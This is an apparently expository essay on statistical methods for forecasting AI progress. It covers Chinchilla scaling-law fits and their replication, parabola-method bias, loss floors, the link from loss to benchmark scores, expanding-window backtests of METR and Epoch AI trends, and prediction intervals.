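The envelope method takes losses from smoothed curves. Hoffmann and colleagues used Gaussian weights, which are largest at the centre and fade towards the edges, over a window of 10 training steps. They don't state whether the window extends to both sides of each step, but this hardly affects the losses. A run on 5 billion tokens takes 10,000 steps at half a million tokens per step, the batch size in one of their comparisons. A trailing average would lag by about 4.5 steps near the end of such a run and overstate the loss by roughly 0.0001. The error would be only 0.001 if the loss fell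 ten times as fast.

A two-sided window also does not give the forecaster an unfair advantage here, because all the steps belong to a finished run and the aim is to predict the loss of a larger run that nobody has trained. The artefact would return if someone used the smoothed curve to show that the run's own next steps were predictable.

Reading a loss partway through a run can cause a larger bias. A model usually improves as its learning rate falls, so halfway through a long run its loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned for half the length. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this effect made short training look worse than it was in the 2020 study and contributed to its conclusion favoring large models. In their own envelope, every selected point came from the last 15% of a run, so the learning-rate schedule was at most 18% too long for any of them. They found clear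 harm only when the schedule was more than 25% too long.

Noise in the losses matters more than the smoothing because, at a fixed compute budget, loss changes little with model size near the minimum. With the corrected constants, a model 1.8 times too large for a budget of $10^{21}$ FLOP has a loss only 0.01 above the minimum. A run can therefore have the lowest loss at a given budget by chance, even if its size is far from the best one, and interpolation doesn't help with this. Neighbouring points among the 1,500 often come from the same run, so resampling them one at a time would give an interval that is too narrow. An analyst should resample whole runs instead.

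### The replication

The direct fit disagreed with the other two methods, and its estimate of 0.46 lay outside its own interval. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated this by reconstructing the data from a published chart. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its point on the chart, and its loss from the point's colour, to within about 0.01. This gave 245 runs, of which they left out five with very high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

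They found that the optimiser had stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the penalty over the runs instead of adding it up. Averaging made each improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the improvements became small enough to stop the optimiser well before it reached the minimum. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

Early stopping also explains the narrow interval. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated it by refitting the law to many resampled datasets, but each refit stopped close to its starting point and gave nearly the same answer. Their interval for $a$ was 0.001 wide, compared with about 0.05 in the replication. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval 50 times narrower would need 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. They probably ran fewer than 500.

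Rounding caused a separate error, because the paper reported $\beta$ as 0.28 while its source files contained 0.2849. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term too large by a factor of $(10^{11})^{0.0049}$, or about 13%. Restoring the missing digits removed most of the misfit, but the original constants still fitted the reconstructed data significantly worse than the corrected ones.

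| Constant | Original, unrounded | Corrected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The corrected value of $a$ is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.02, which agrees with the estimates from the envelope and the parabolas. For Gopher's budget of $5.76\times10^{23}$ FLOP, the original constants give an optimum of 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. The corrected constants give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's values.

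The correction also raises $\gamma$ from 0.155 to 0.178, so the forecast loss falls faster. If compute doubles every six months, the reducible part of the loss halves every 34 months instead of every 39.

The estimates remain very uncertain. Including the five outliers raises $\beta$ to 0.45 and $B$ to 12,530, although $a$ stays at 0.51. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of $10^{26}$ FLOP or more.

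### Bias in the parabola method

Meta used the parabola method for its Llama 3 models, and several other large laboratories have used it too. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the method can give wrong answers even on noise-free data. They calculated losses directly from the formula at five budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP. At each budget they used 15 model sizes, from one sixteenth of the true best size to 16 times it. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, the method recovered the best split exactly. With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, it recovered the growth rate but got the level wrong.

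The error arises from fitting a symmetric parabola to an asymmetric loss curve. At $10^{21}$ FLOP in this example, the best model has 1.82 billion parameters and a loss of 2.329. A model one-sixteenth that size has a loss of 2.592, and a model 16 times larger has a loss of 2.564. The minimum of a parabola through these three points is shifted away from the side with the higher loss, which makes the estimated best model size 8% too large. Fitting all 15 points reduces the error to about 5%.

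The shift is the same at every budget, so it changes the height of the line through the best sizes but not its slope. In terms of tokens, the true and fitted laws are

$$D_{\text{true}} = 10^{-0.555}\,C^{0.548}, \qquad D_{\text{fitted}} = 10^{-0.578}\,C^{0.548}$$

For a budget of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the true law gives 4.04 trillion tokens and the fitted one 3.83 trillion, or 5% too few. This error would waste less than 0.1% of the compute because loss changes little near the optimum. But the waste grows roughly with the square of the error, so larger errors can waste a lot of compute.

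Some errors in the simulations are larger. With exponents of 0.46 and 0.15, the method gives a token count that is 23% too low. Testing only sizes between half and twice the best size reduces that error to 1.7%. But a narrow range also makes the method more sensitive to off-centre sampling, which can happen because nobody knows the best size in advance. If the tested sizes are off-centre by the same factor at every budget, the level of the line is wrong again. If they drift further off-centre as budgets grow, the slope is wrong too, and the error increases with extrapolation. Together, these problems produced errors of up to 35%.

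Czech and colleagues then read the Llama 3 data from Meta's published chart. The parabolas, extrapolated to the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model, gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit did. They estimate that training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth \$1.4 million, with a 90% interval from \$412,000 to \$2.9 million.

That figure treats the direct fit as the truth. A simulation with Llama 3's nearly equal exponents and drifting sizes produced a waste of only 0.2%, so those two problems alone can't explain the gap. Removing off-centre points and budgets without a clear minimum in loss made the two methods agree closely, which suggests that the choice of runs caused most of the difference.

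Their remedy is to fit the whole formula but search over only the two exponents, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For any given $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the formula is linear in $E$, $A$ and $B$, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of those three exactly. This avoids a problem with the usual search over all five parameters, where changing $A$ or $B$ barely affects the error near the minimum, so an optimiser may stop before it has determined them.

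On noisy simulated data, the largest error in $a$ was 716% for parabolas, 44% for a careful direct fit and 34% for the new method. These errors come from a deliberately hard case with very unequal exponents and drifting sizes. But even with equal exponents and perfectly centred sizes, the parabola estimates had about eight times the variance of the other two. All the simulations assume the loss formula is correct, so they show which method best recovers its constants but don't test whether real models will follow it.

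### The floor and the exponents

Nobody can observe the floor $E$ directly, and an error in it changes the exponents. Suppose the loss along the best split is $L = E + kC^{-\gamma}$ and an analyst assumes a floor of $E'$. Plotting $\log(L-E')$ against $\log C$ then gives a line whose slope, ignoring the sign, is

$$\gamma\,\frac{L-E}{L-E'}$$

If $E'$ is too low, the denominator is too large and the exponent comes out too small. The distortion is worst for the largest models, because their losses are closest to the true floor.

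The next table shows how this affects a forecast. The true losses follow the corrected constants, with a floor of 1.817. The analyst uses the original floor of 1.693 and chooses the other constants to match the true losses at $10^{19}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP, which gives an exponent of 0.152 instead of 0.178.

| Training compute (FLOP) | True loss | Fit with a low floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
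| $10^{19}$ | 2.927 | 2.927 | 0 |
| $10^{20}$ | 2.553 | 2.562 | +0.009 |
| $10^{21}$ | 2.306 | 2.306 | 0 |
| $10^{23}$ | 2.032 | 1.997 | −0.035 |
| $10^{25}$ | 1.912 | 1.844 | −0.068 |

Within the fitted range, the two curves differ by less than 0.01, about as much as the noise in a clean experiment. At $10^{25}$ FLOP, the forecast loss is too low by 0.068, and reaching it would take over 1,000 times that much compute.

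Refits of the reconstructed Chinchilla data show the same link between the floor and the exponents. When Czech and colleagues changed only how the fit penalises errors, the floor rose from 1.83 to 1.91, $\alpha$ from 0.32 to 0.35 and $\beta$ from 0.41 to 0.46.

For this reason, an analyst should judge a fit on runs larger than any used to make it. A single run at $10^{23}$ FLOP would reveal a wrong floor if its loss were accurate to about 0.01. Both curves pass close to the runs in the middle of the range, so holding out a random sample of those would not reveal the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, recommends this kind of test and also advises checking the residuals for a pattern.

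Hoffmann and colleagues found that with a larger Huber threshold, their formula fit the small runs too closely and predicted held-out larger runs poorly. Their plot of best model size against compute also bent slightly downwards on log scales, so lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the envelope gave different forecasts. They warned that their recommended sizes might still be too large at high compute budgets.

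### How much the fitting choices matter

Few scaling studies give readers enough information to check for such problems. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers, 45 of which fitted a specific law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 shared the scores or trained models. Most did not meaningfully validate the law. Those that did mainly checked it against larger models, and the field has no agreed limit on how far a law can extrapolate.

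Li and colleagues also refitted the laws themselves, changing one choice at a time. They used the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, a second published dataset and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Every choice they tried affected the result to some extent:

- **Range of data.** When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the best ratio at large budgets came out below 18. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it came out above 22. Removing the largest models also shifted the answer considerably.
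- **Learning rate.** Using one learning rate for every model, instead of finding the best rate for each size, changed the fitted law dramatically.
- **Starting point.** On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, starting the optimiser from the published constants gave a law nearly identical to the published one. A search from thousands of starting points found a different law with a lower error.
- **Penalty for errors.** Switching between squared, absolute and Huber errors mattered less than most other choices, but still gave a wide range of recommended sizes.

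The token ratio result is especially worrying because a study that tests only a narrow range may simply confirm the assumption behind that range. The starting-point result shows how a replication can seem to succeed when the optimiser was started at the original answer and only stayed near it.

The survey's comparisons often measure how close a refit comes to the law that Hoffmann and colleagues published, even though the replication had already shown that one version of that law was wrong. The refits are also extrapolated to the scale of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, from data in which the largest models had only about 16 billion, so small differences between fits can become large. Li and colleagues offer a checklist for reporting but acknowledge that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

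### From loss to benchmark scores

A forecast of loss is of little use to someone who wants to know what a model will be able to do. The usual next step is to fit benchmark scores to loss with a curve such as

$$\text{score} = p + q\,e^{cx}$$

where $x$ measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often this works. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

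A benchmark's scoring rule can cause a sudden rise in scores. Suppose an answer is marked correct only if all 20 of its tokens are right, and errors are independent. If accuracy per token improves from 80% to 90% to 95%, the score rises from 1% to 12% to 36%. Partial credit would show steadier progress. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a careful choice of metric removes some but not all of the irregular behaviour on benchmarks.

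The validation text matters too. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another. With the same models and scores, the order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text.

Of ten tasks compared across two separate studies, three had clearly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve in one study and changed direction in the other, possibly because the studies offered different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, one study showed no trend because its models covered too small a range of losses.

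The 39% figure describes one set of small models and isn't a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two projects and expect that better methods may solve some of the problems. Still, the tasks were standard, so an analyst can't assume that a new benchmark will scale predictably.

Loss predicts ability much better when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 result in which models with the same loss had matching capabilities despite differences in size, architecture, training settings and tokenizer, but only if they were trained on the same data. A laboratory that scales up a fixed recipe can meet that condition, so it can reasonably use small runs to predict the scores of its next large one, after checking that each benchmark follows a regular curve.

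A forecast over several years can't meet the condition, because developers change their training data between generations. Reasoning models also receive further training after learning to predict text, and the loss formula doesn't cover that stage. Errors in the loss forecast add to the problem. In the example with the low floor, the error of 0.068 at $10^{25}$ FLOP is more than half of the improvement from $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$, so even a perfect curve from loss to scores would give a badly inflated score.

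*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formulas for converting loss to benchmark scores with a neural network that receives more information than a single loss value. Such a network can represent scores that fall or change direction, but it has to learn those patterns from past models. For benchmark forecasts beyond the next model generation, extending the benchmark series directly is usually safer because it avoids the conversion from loss. It still assumes that past progress will continue.

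## Testing a method on data it has not seen

A close fit to past data isn't enough to choose between methods for extending a benchmark series directly. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis posted online, fits four models to METR's results. They fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. The comparison leaves out one observation at a time, so the models can use the related results around each missing one to estimate it, which is much easier than forecasting.

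Most published AI trends have had no harder test than this. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they judged both their own curves and METR's on the data used to fit them. Kwa and colleagues checked that the trend from 2023 to 2025, without their shortest tasks, agrees with the trend since 2019. But they were using later horizons to predict earlier ones they already knew. They expect real forecasts to have larger errors than their extrapolation implies.

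### The expanding-window test

An expanding-window test repeats the forecaster's task at many past dates:

1. Write down the candidate methods, the forecast horizon, the error measure and the rule for building the series.
2. Choose a first cutoff that leaves enough points to fit every candidate, and delete everything that came later.
3. Build the series from what remains, fit each candidate, and forecast the scores of later releases up to the horizon.
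4. Compare the forecasts with the raw scores.
5. Move the cutoff to the next release and repeat until no later data remain.
6. Make naive forecasts for exactly the same releases and score them in the same way.

The usual error measure is the root mean square error. For $m$ forecasts $f_i$ and outcomes $y_i$,

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i-f_i)^2}, \qquad \text{relative error}=\frac{\text{RMSE of the method}}{\text{RMSE of the naive forecast}}$$

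A relative error below 1 means that the method beat the naive forecast.

The naive forecasts are the last value alone and the last value plus average past growth. If $y_1$ and $y_n$ are the first and last scores before the cutoff and $t_1$ and $t_n$ their dates, the forecasts for a time $h$ after the last score are

$$f_{\text{last}}=y_n, \qquad f_{\text{drift}}=y_n+h\,\frac{y_n-y_1}{t_n-t_1}$$

METR's older task suite provides an example. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 29.6 minutes in October 2024. With a cutoff just after that, the naive forecasts for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 13 months later with a horizon of 289 minutes, are:

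| Naive forecast | Predicted horizon | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 29.6 minutes | 3.3 |
| Last value plus average growth since GPT-4 | 94 minutes | 1.6 |

Adding the average growth halves the error, but the forecast is still too low by a factor of three, or 1.6 doublings. A more elaborate method is useful here only if its error is smaller than that.

One cutoff gives only one such comparison. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) also use a single cutoff in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether firms will build software instead of buying it. They fit METR's trend to models released before February 2025 and compare it with later models. They point out that this comparison can't validate the trend's future path.

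The test horizon should match the forecast's purpose. Long forecasts depend mostly on the slope, so the method that is most accurate six months ahead may not be the most accurate three years ahead. But a series only a few years old contains hardly any separate three-year periods to test on.

Noise in the outcomes also makes it harder to tell which method is better. If METR's error bars for its horizons correspond to a standard error of half a doubling, even a forecaster who knew every model's true horizon would have an RMSE of about that size. A difference of a tenth of a doubling between two methods would then be weak evidence that one is better, unless the test included many releases.

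### The baseline a method has to beat

At the ECI's recent pace, a forecast that repeats the last value will be about seven points too low after six months, so almost any method that continues the trend will do better.

The baseline with average growth is much harder to beat, and whether a fitted line can do so depends on how long shocks last. Suppose there are 13 evenly spaced records, as many as in Epoch AI's recent ECI trend, and the forecast is for four records ahead, or about seven months at that trend's rate of releases. The error variances are:

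| Process behind the series | Last value plus average growth | Fitted line | Relative error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line with independent noise of variance $s^2$ | $2.89s^2$ | $1.63s^2$ | 0.75 |
| Random walk with drift and shocks of variance $\sigma^2$ | $5.33\sigma^2$ | $7.19\sigma^2$ | 1.16 |

The line beats the baseline by a quarter if departures from the trend are temporary, and loses by 16% if they are permanent. The comparison therefore also tests which process fits the series better. But both gaps are modest, so a handful of forecasts could easily favour the wrong method.

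A weak baseline can exaggerate a method's gains in other ways too. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) forecasts how a fixed model would score on newer test questions, using 19 open models and 12 datasets with dated questions. Repeating the latest score, instead of averaging all the earlier ones, cut the average absolute error by about a third on yearly data and a fifth on monthly data. On the monthly data, every time-series method tested did better than repeating the latest score. Comparing those methods only with the historical average would have overstated their gain, because repeating the latest score already provides part of it. The series follow unchanged models, so the percentages don't apply to progress between models.

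### Records in speedrunning and machine learning

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It uses data from speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a computer game in the shortest time, because the record series are long. The data cover 25 categories with 1,731 world records in total, while the longest series in the paper's machine learning data has only 14 results.

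They found that improvements shrink as records accumulate. If $R_t$ is the $t$-th record time in a category, their model is

$$\ln\ln\frac{R_t}{R_{t+1}}=\alpha+\beta\ln t+\varepsilon$$

With $\beta$ at −1, the tenth improvement is typically about a tenth as large as the first on a log scale. Each category has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but the model assumes that these come from common distributions. Records from other categories can therefore help estimate the values for a category with few records.

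The baseline in all their tests was a forecast of no improvement. For machine learning, they used benchmark results up to November 2021 and held out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. The table uses their mean $L^2$ error, which gives large misses more weight.

| Test | Forecasts | No improvement | Model | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the next speedrunning record | 1,481 | 3.33% | 3.20% | 0.96 |
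| Speedrunning record eight weeks later | 775 | 3.99% | 3.17% | 0.79 |
| Size of the last machine learning improvement | 254 | 24.0% | 16.9% | 0.70 |

The baseline can't be right in the two tests of improvement size, because a new record is by definition an improvement. The eight-week test is fairer, since a record may well stand for eight weeks. For that test, Erdil and Sevilla fitted each category separately and added a model of the time between records.

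They also compared the speedrunning model with a stronger baseline, a weighted average of recent improvements, which had an error of 3.32%. The model's advantage over this baseline was not statistically significant ($p=0.15$), though they had chosen the baseline's weights after seeing the results, which worked in its favor. The machine learning series were too short for a good baseline of this kind, so the result there shows that the size of improvements is partly predictable, but not that the model predicts it better than average past growth does.

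The machine learning test also has a weakness in its timing. Erdil and Sevilla held out each benchmark's last improvement and fitted the model to the earlier improvements on all benchmarks together, apparently without a common cutoff date. A forecast for an improvement made in 2018 could therefore draw on results from 2021.

How well a model appears to perform also depends on the error measure. For the size of the next speedrunning record, the model cuts the $L^2$ error by only 4% but the mean absolute error by 23%. A few very large improvements, which no method predicted, dominate the $L^2$ error. An analyst who picks the measure after seeing both results can make the model look nearly useless or quite good.

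### How hindsight gets into a test

An expanding-window test is only as good as its cutoffs. Later information can get past them in several ways:

| Source of hindsight | How it shows | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing or interpolating the whole series before splitting it | Forecasts change when the analyst deletes the data after the cutoff | Rebuild the series from raw scores at every cutoff |
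| Using revised scores | Errors grow when the analyst repeats the test on saved data vintages | Use the scores as published at each cutoff |
| Scoring against smoothed outcomes | Errors shrink as the smoothing window widens | Score against the raw result for each release |
| Choosing candidates after seeing the data | The winner contains a feature, such as a break date, that nobody could have named at the first cutoffs | Publish the list of candidates and count only later data |

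Suppose an index reaches a record of 150 points, then a record of 154 points 60 days later, and the cutoff falls 45 days after the first record. If the analyst interpolated before splitting the data, the training data end at 153 and are rising at 24 points a year. If the analyst rebuilds the series using only the data available at the cutoff, it ends with the record of 150.

Interpolated outcomes cause a milder problem. If the cutoff falls on a record, each daily outcome before the next record is a weighted average of a known score and an unknown one. For a forecaster who knows the average growth, the mean squared error over those days is a third of the squared error at the next record. This makes every method look more accurate, so it distorts the size of the errors more than the ranking of the methods.

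Deleting the later data from the raw files and rerunning the whole analysis catches any leak in the processing, because the forecast should not change. Another check is to run the full test on simulated random walks with drift. No method should consistently beat the average-growth baseline on these series, so a clear win points to a leak. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) simulates series with a known trend that is flat, straight, levelling off or exponential, and divides the slope of the forecast by the true slope. Someone forecasting AI trends could use this to check whether a method could have followed a plateau if there had been one.

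Revised scores are hard to avoid in AI because METR and Epoch AI both change old values. The larger problem is that many of the scores didn't exist at the cutoff. Kwa and colleagues introduced time horizons in March 2025, so nobody could have made the October 2024 forecast in the example above. The choice of series may also involve hindsight, since a measure with a messy history is less likely to become popular.

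Rerunning an analysis cannot show that the analyst chose the candidates after seeing the data. Costa therefore recommends that a dated forecast come with a testing protocol written and frozen before the results are in.

### Backtests from 2024 and 2025

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran an early expanding-window test on language models. They took 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, split the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, and fitted each method to the earlier groups to predict the next one.

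The methods predict benchmark scores from either training compute or release date. Some predict the score directly with an S-curve. Others first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it to a score with an S-curve. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. The table gives the RMSE for frontier models in percentage points.

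| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A good fit does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Every straight line in the study had an $R^2$ above 0.91, but forecasts that went from compute through Elo were off by nearly 20 points.

The direct route from compute resembles the approach in David Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict the average over many tasks from compute but not the scores on individual tasks. They adopted his adjustment for models trained on more data than is optimal for their size, but the direct route still had an error of 11.9 points.

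Pimpale and colleagues took more care than most to avoid hindsight. They re-estimated PC-1 at each cutoff using only the data available by then, and left out the benchmark they were predicting. They describe no such step for Elo, although a model's rating depends on which other models it competes with. They also warn that some of their test periods lasted only two months.

The evaluation did not include a naive forecast for comparison, so an error of 8.2 points is hard to judge. A forecast that repeated the best score so far might have done about as well over two months.

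For their actual forecasts, they used the route from release date through Elo, because almost every frontier model has a release date and an Elo score. In February 2025 they forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for a model to fix. They predicted 54% with a simple agent set-up and 87% with the best set-ups.

The two forecasts missed in opposite directions. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the higher forecast. With mini-SWE-agent, a minimal set-up, the same model scored about 74%, or 20 points above the lower forecast. That set-up isn't identical to the one in the study, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out the new reasoning models and might be too cautious. Most of the advantage they expected from elaborate set-ups had disappeared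 within a year.

Some of their other forecasts have ranges so wide that they could not easily be wrong. For example, they expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

The most thorough test so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published on 16 April 2026. It compares eight curves on four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built for the study. One index combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the other uses WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

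| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| One straight line | $a+bt$ |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | Two independent straight lines |
| Straight line with at most one bend | BIC decides whether to include the bend |
| Line with logarithmic acceleration | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ |

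Epoch AI prepared four versions of each series. One included only models that set a record on release, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by carrying the best score forward and the other by interpolating between records.

At each cutoff, Epoch AI fitted all the curves by least squares, calculated their RMSE on later data, and then added one observation. It scored forecasts of the next point and of all points within three, six, nine and 12 months, and chose six months in advance as the main horizon. For the two series of individual releases, it calculated errors on both the releases and the daily values interpolated between them.

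The last column of the next table shows how many six-month periods fit between the first cutoff and the publication date without overlapping.

| Measure | First cutoff | Best curve | Separate six-month periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Separate lines | 3 |
| METR 50% horizon | January 2024 | Separate lines | 4 |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Separate lines | 3 |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | One straight line | 2 |

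On the three measures that favoured separate lines, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate.

The WeirdML result could mean that the acceleration is narrower than the other measures suggest. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. But the WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change of pace.

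To test how stable the rankings were, Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation at a time, or one block of 10% of the days in a daily series. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns was added to the set of best curves. In a series of 20 observations or fewer, a single rerun meets that threshold. Epoch AI calls the check approximate. It can reveal a result that depends on one model, but it doesn't measure how often chance would produce the same winner.

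Epoch AI doesn't say when it decided to fit reasoning models separately from other models, though it had already found the speed-up in earlier ECI data. At the first cutoffs for the ECI and METR's time horizons, there were no reasoning models to fit, and Epoch AI doesn't explain what the split curve predicted in those periods. The later cutoffs are a fairer test of the split, because a forecaster could have proposed it in early 2025.

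Even then, the forecaster would have needed to know which kind of model was coming next. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, in February 2025. At that time, the lines that Epoch AI later fitted to the ECI for reasoning and non-reasoning models were about eight points apart, or roughly seven months of progress. A test that uses each future model's type gives this curve information that the other seven curves can't use.

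**Interpolated and joint data.** Epoch AI doesn't say whether it rebuilt the interpolated series at each cutoff. If it didn't, the training data often contained information about the next record. This can't explain the main result, because Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions without interpolation. Epoch AI also doesn't mention re-estimating the ECI or its two new indices at each cutoff. Failing to do so would affect all four ways of preparing the data. Only METR's horizons avoid this problem, because METR estimates each model's horizon separately.

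**Independent test points.** Epoch AI doesn't report how many test points it had. Moving the cutoff by one release at a time produces many forecasts, but their six-month periods overlap heavily, so they share most of their outcomes. The two to four separate periods in the table better reflect the amount of evidence. With three separate periods, one of two equally good methods would win all three a quarter of the time. Using four measures doesn't give four times the evidence either, because they share many models and some data.

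The choice of candidate curves also limits the conclusions. The candidates don't include a naive forecast (the last value plus average growth), so the study ranks the curves without showing that any of them beats one. Epoch AI also ordered the curves from constant progress to ever faster growth. Only a bend or a split could represent a slowdown, so the test could not favour a gradual plateau.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a single straight line from 2023 onwards forecasts too little progress in programming and mathematics, but weak evidence that separate lines forecast better than the other accelerating curves.

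However, publishing the list created a fairer test, because nobody can have chosen these eight curves to suit data from after 16 April 2026. The ECI's records up to September 2026 stayed close to the straight line for reasoning models. This is only slight evidence against the fastest-growing curves, because few of those records came out after the study and Epoch AI used them when it refitted the line. A proper comparison would freeze each curve as it stood in April, add both naive forecasts, and score them all on the raw results of later releases.

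## Putting an interval around the forecast

A forecast needs an interval wide enough to allow for errors as large as those the method made when tested on later data. This is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain a future observation, such as the best model's time horizon two years from now. Published AI trends often come instead with a confidence interval for the slope, which is a range of growth rates that fit the data reasonably well. More data can shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing, but the next model can still land well above or below the trend.

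### Five sources of error

| Source | Example in an AI series | Do more past data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A horizon that is off by a factor of two | Partly, because models share some of the error |
| Estimation | A slope that is too steep because of one lucky record | Yes |
| Future shocks | A release that is much better than the trend implied | No |
| Choice of curve | An exponential where growth is levelling off | Slowly |
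| Change in the process | Spending on compute stops growing | No |

A confidence interval for the slope accounts for estimation error and some measurement error. The usual prediction intervals also account for future shocks, but they are reliable only if the curve is right and the process doesn't change.

### The line and the random walk

Take a series with $T$ past changes, and so $T+1$ evenly spaced observations, and forecast $h$ periods beyond the last one. If the series follows a fixed line with independent residuals of standard deviation $s$, the forecast error has three parts:

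- The future observation has its own residual, with variance $s^2$.
- The fitted level in the middle of the sample has variance $s^2/(T+1)$.
- The fitted slope has variance $12s^2/\big(T(T+1)(T+2)\big)$, and the forecast date is $h+T/2$ periods from the middle, so the slope's error grows by that distance.

These parts are independent of each other, so their variances add up:

$$V_{\text{line}} = s^2\left[1+\frac{1}{T+1}+\frac{12\,(h+T/2)^2}{T(T+1)(T+2)}\right]$$

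For a random walk with drift, the forecast is the last value plus $h$ times the average past change. The $h$ future shocks contribute $hs^2$, where $s$ is now the standard deviation of one shock. The average of $T$ changes has variance $s^2/T$, and multiplying the average by $h$ multiplies its variance by $h^2$. Future shocks don't affect the past average, so

$$V_{\text{walk}} = s^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{T}\right)$$

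Suppose $s$ is 0.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale (a factor of 1.26), the series has 20 quarterly changes, and the forecast is eight quarters ahead. The line's error variance is $0.01\times1.47$, so its standard deviation is 0.121. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% range of 0.24 either way, or a factor of about 1.7. The random walk's variance is $0.01\times(8+3.2)=0.112$, so its standard deviation is 0.335 and its 95% range is a factor of about 4.5 either way.

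| Quarters ahead | 95% range, fixed line | 95% range, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times either way | 1.6 times either way |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 17 |

The two models give similar results for next quarter but very different ones for five years from now. Even with unlimited past data, the eight-quarter ranges would narrow only to 1.6 and 3.6, because most of the error comes from unpredictable future changes.

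These figures assume that $s$ is known. An analyst who estimates $s$ from 20 changes should replace 1.96 with 2.09, the value from Student's t distribution. This widens the random walk's range from 4.5 to 5.0. For unevenly spaced releases, $h$ and $T$ can be lengths of time, with $s^2$ as the variance of the shocks per unit of time.

### Choosing between them on a short series

The correlation between successive changes is direct evidence of whether a series follows a fixed line or a random walk. Around a fixed line, an unusually high point produces a large rise and then a small one, so neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.5. In a random walk, the correlation is zero. With 20 changes, the standard error of that correlation is about 0.22, so an estimate near −0.5 favours the line and one above zero favours the random walk, but an estimate of −0.25 doesn't distinguish between them.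 Epoch AI's 13 records have only 12 changes, which raises the standard error to 0.29.

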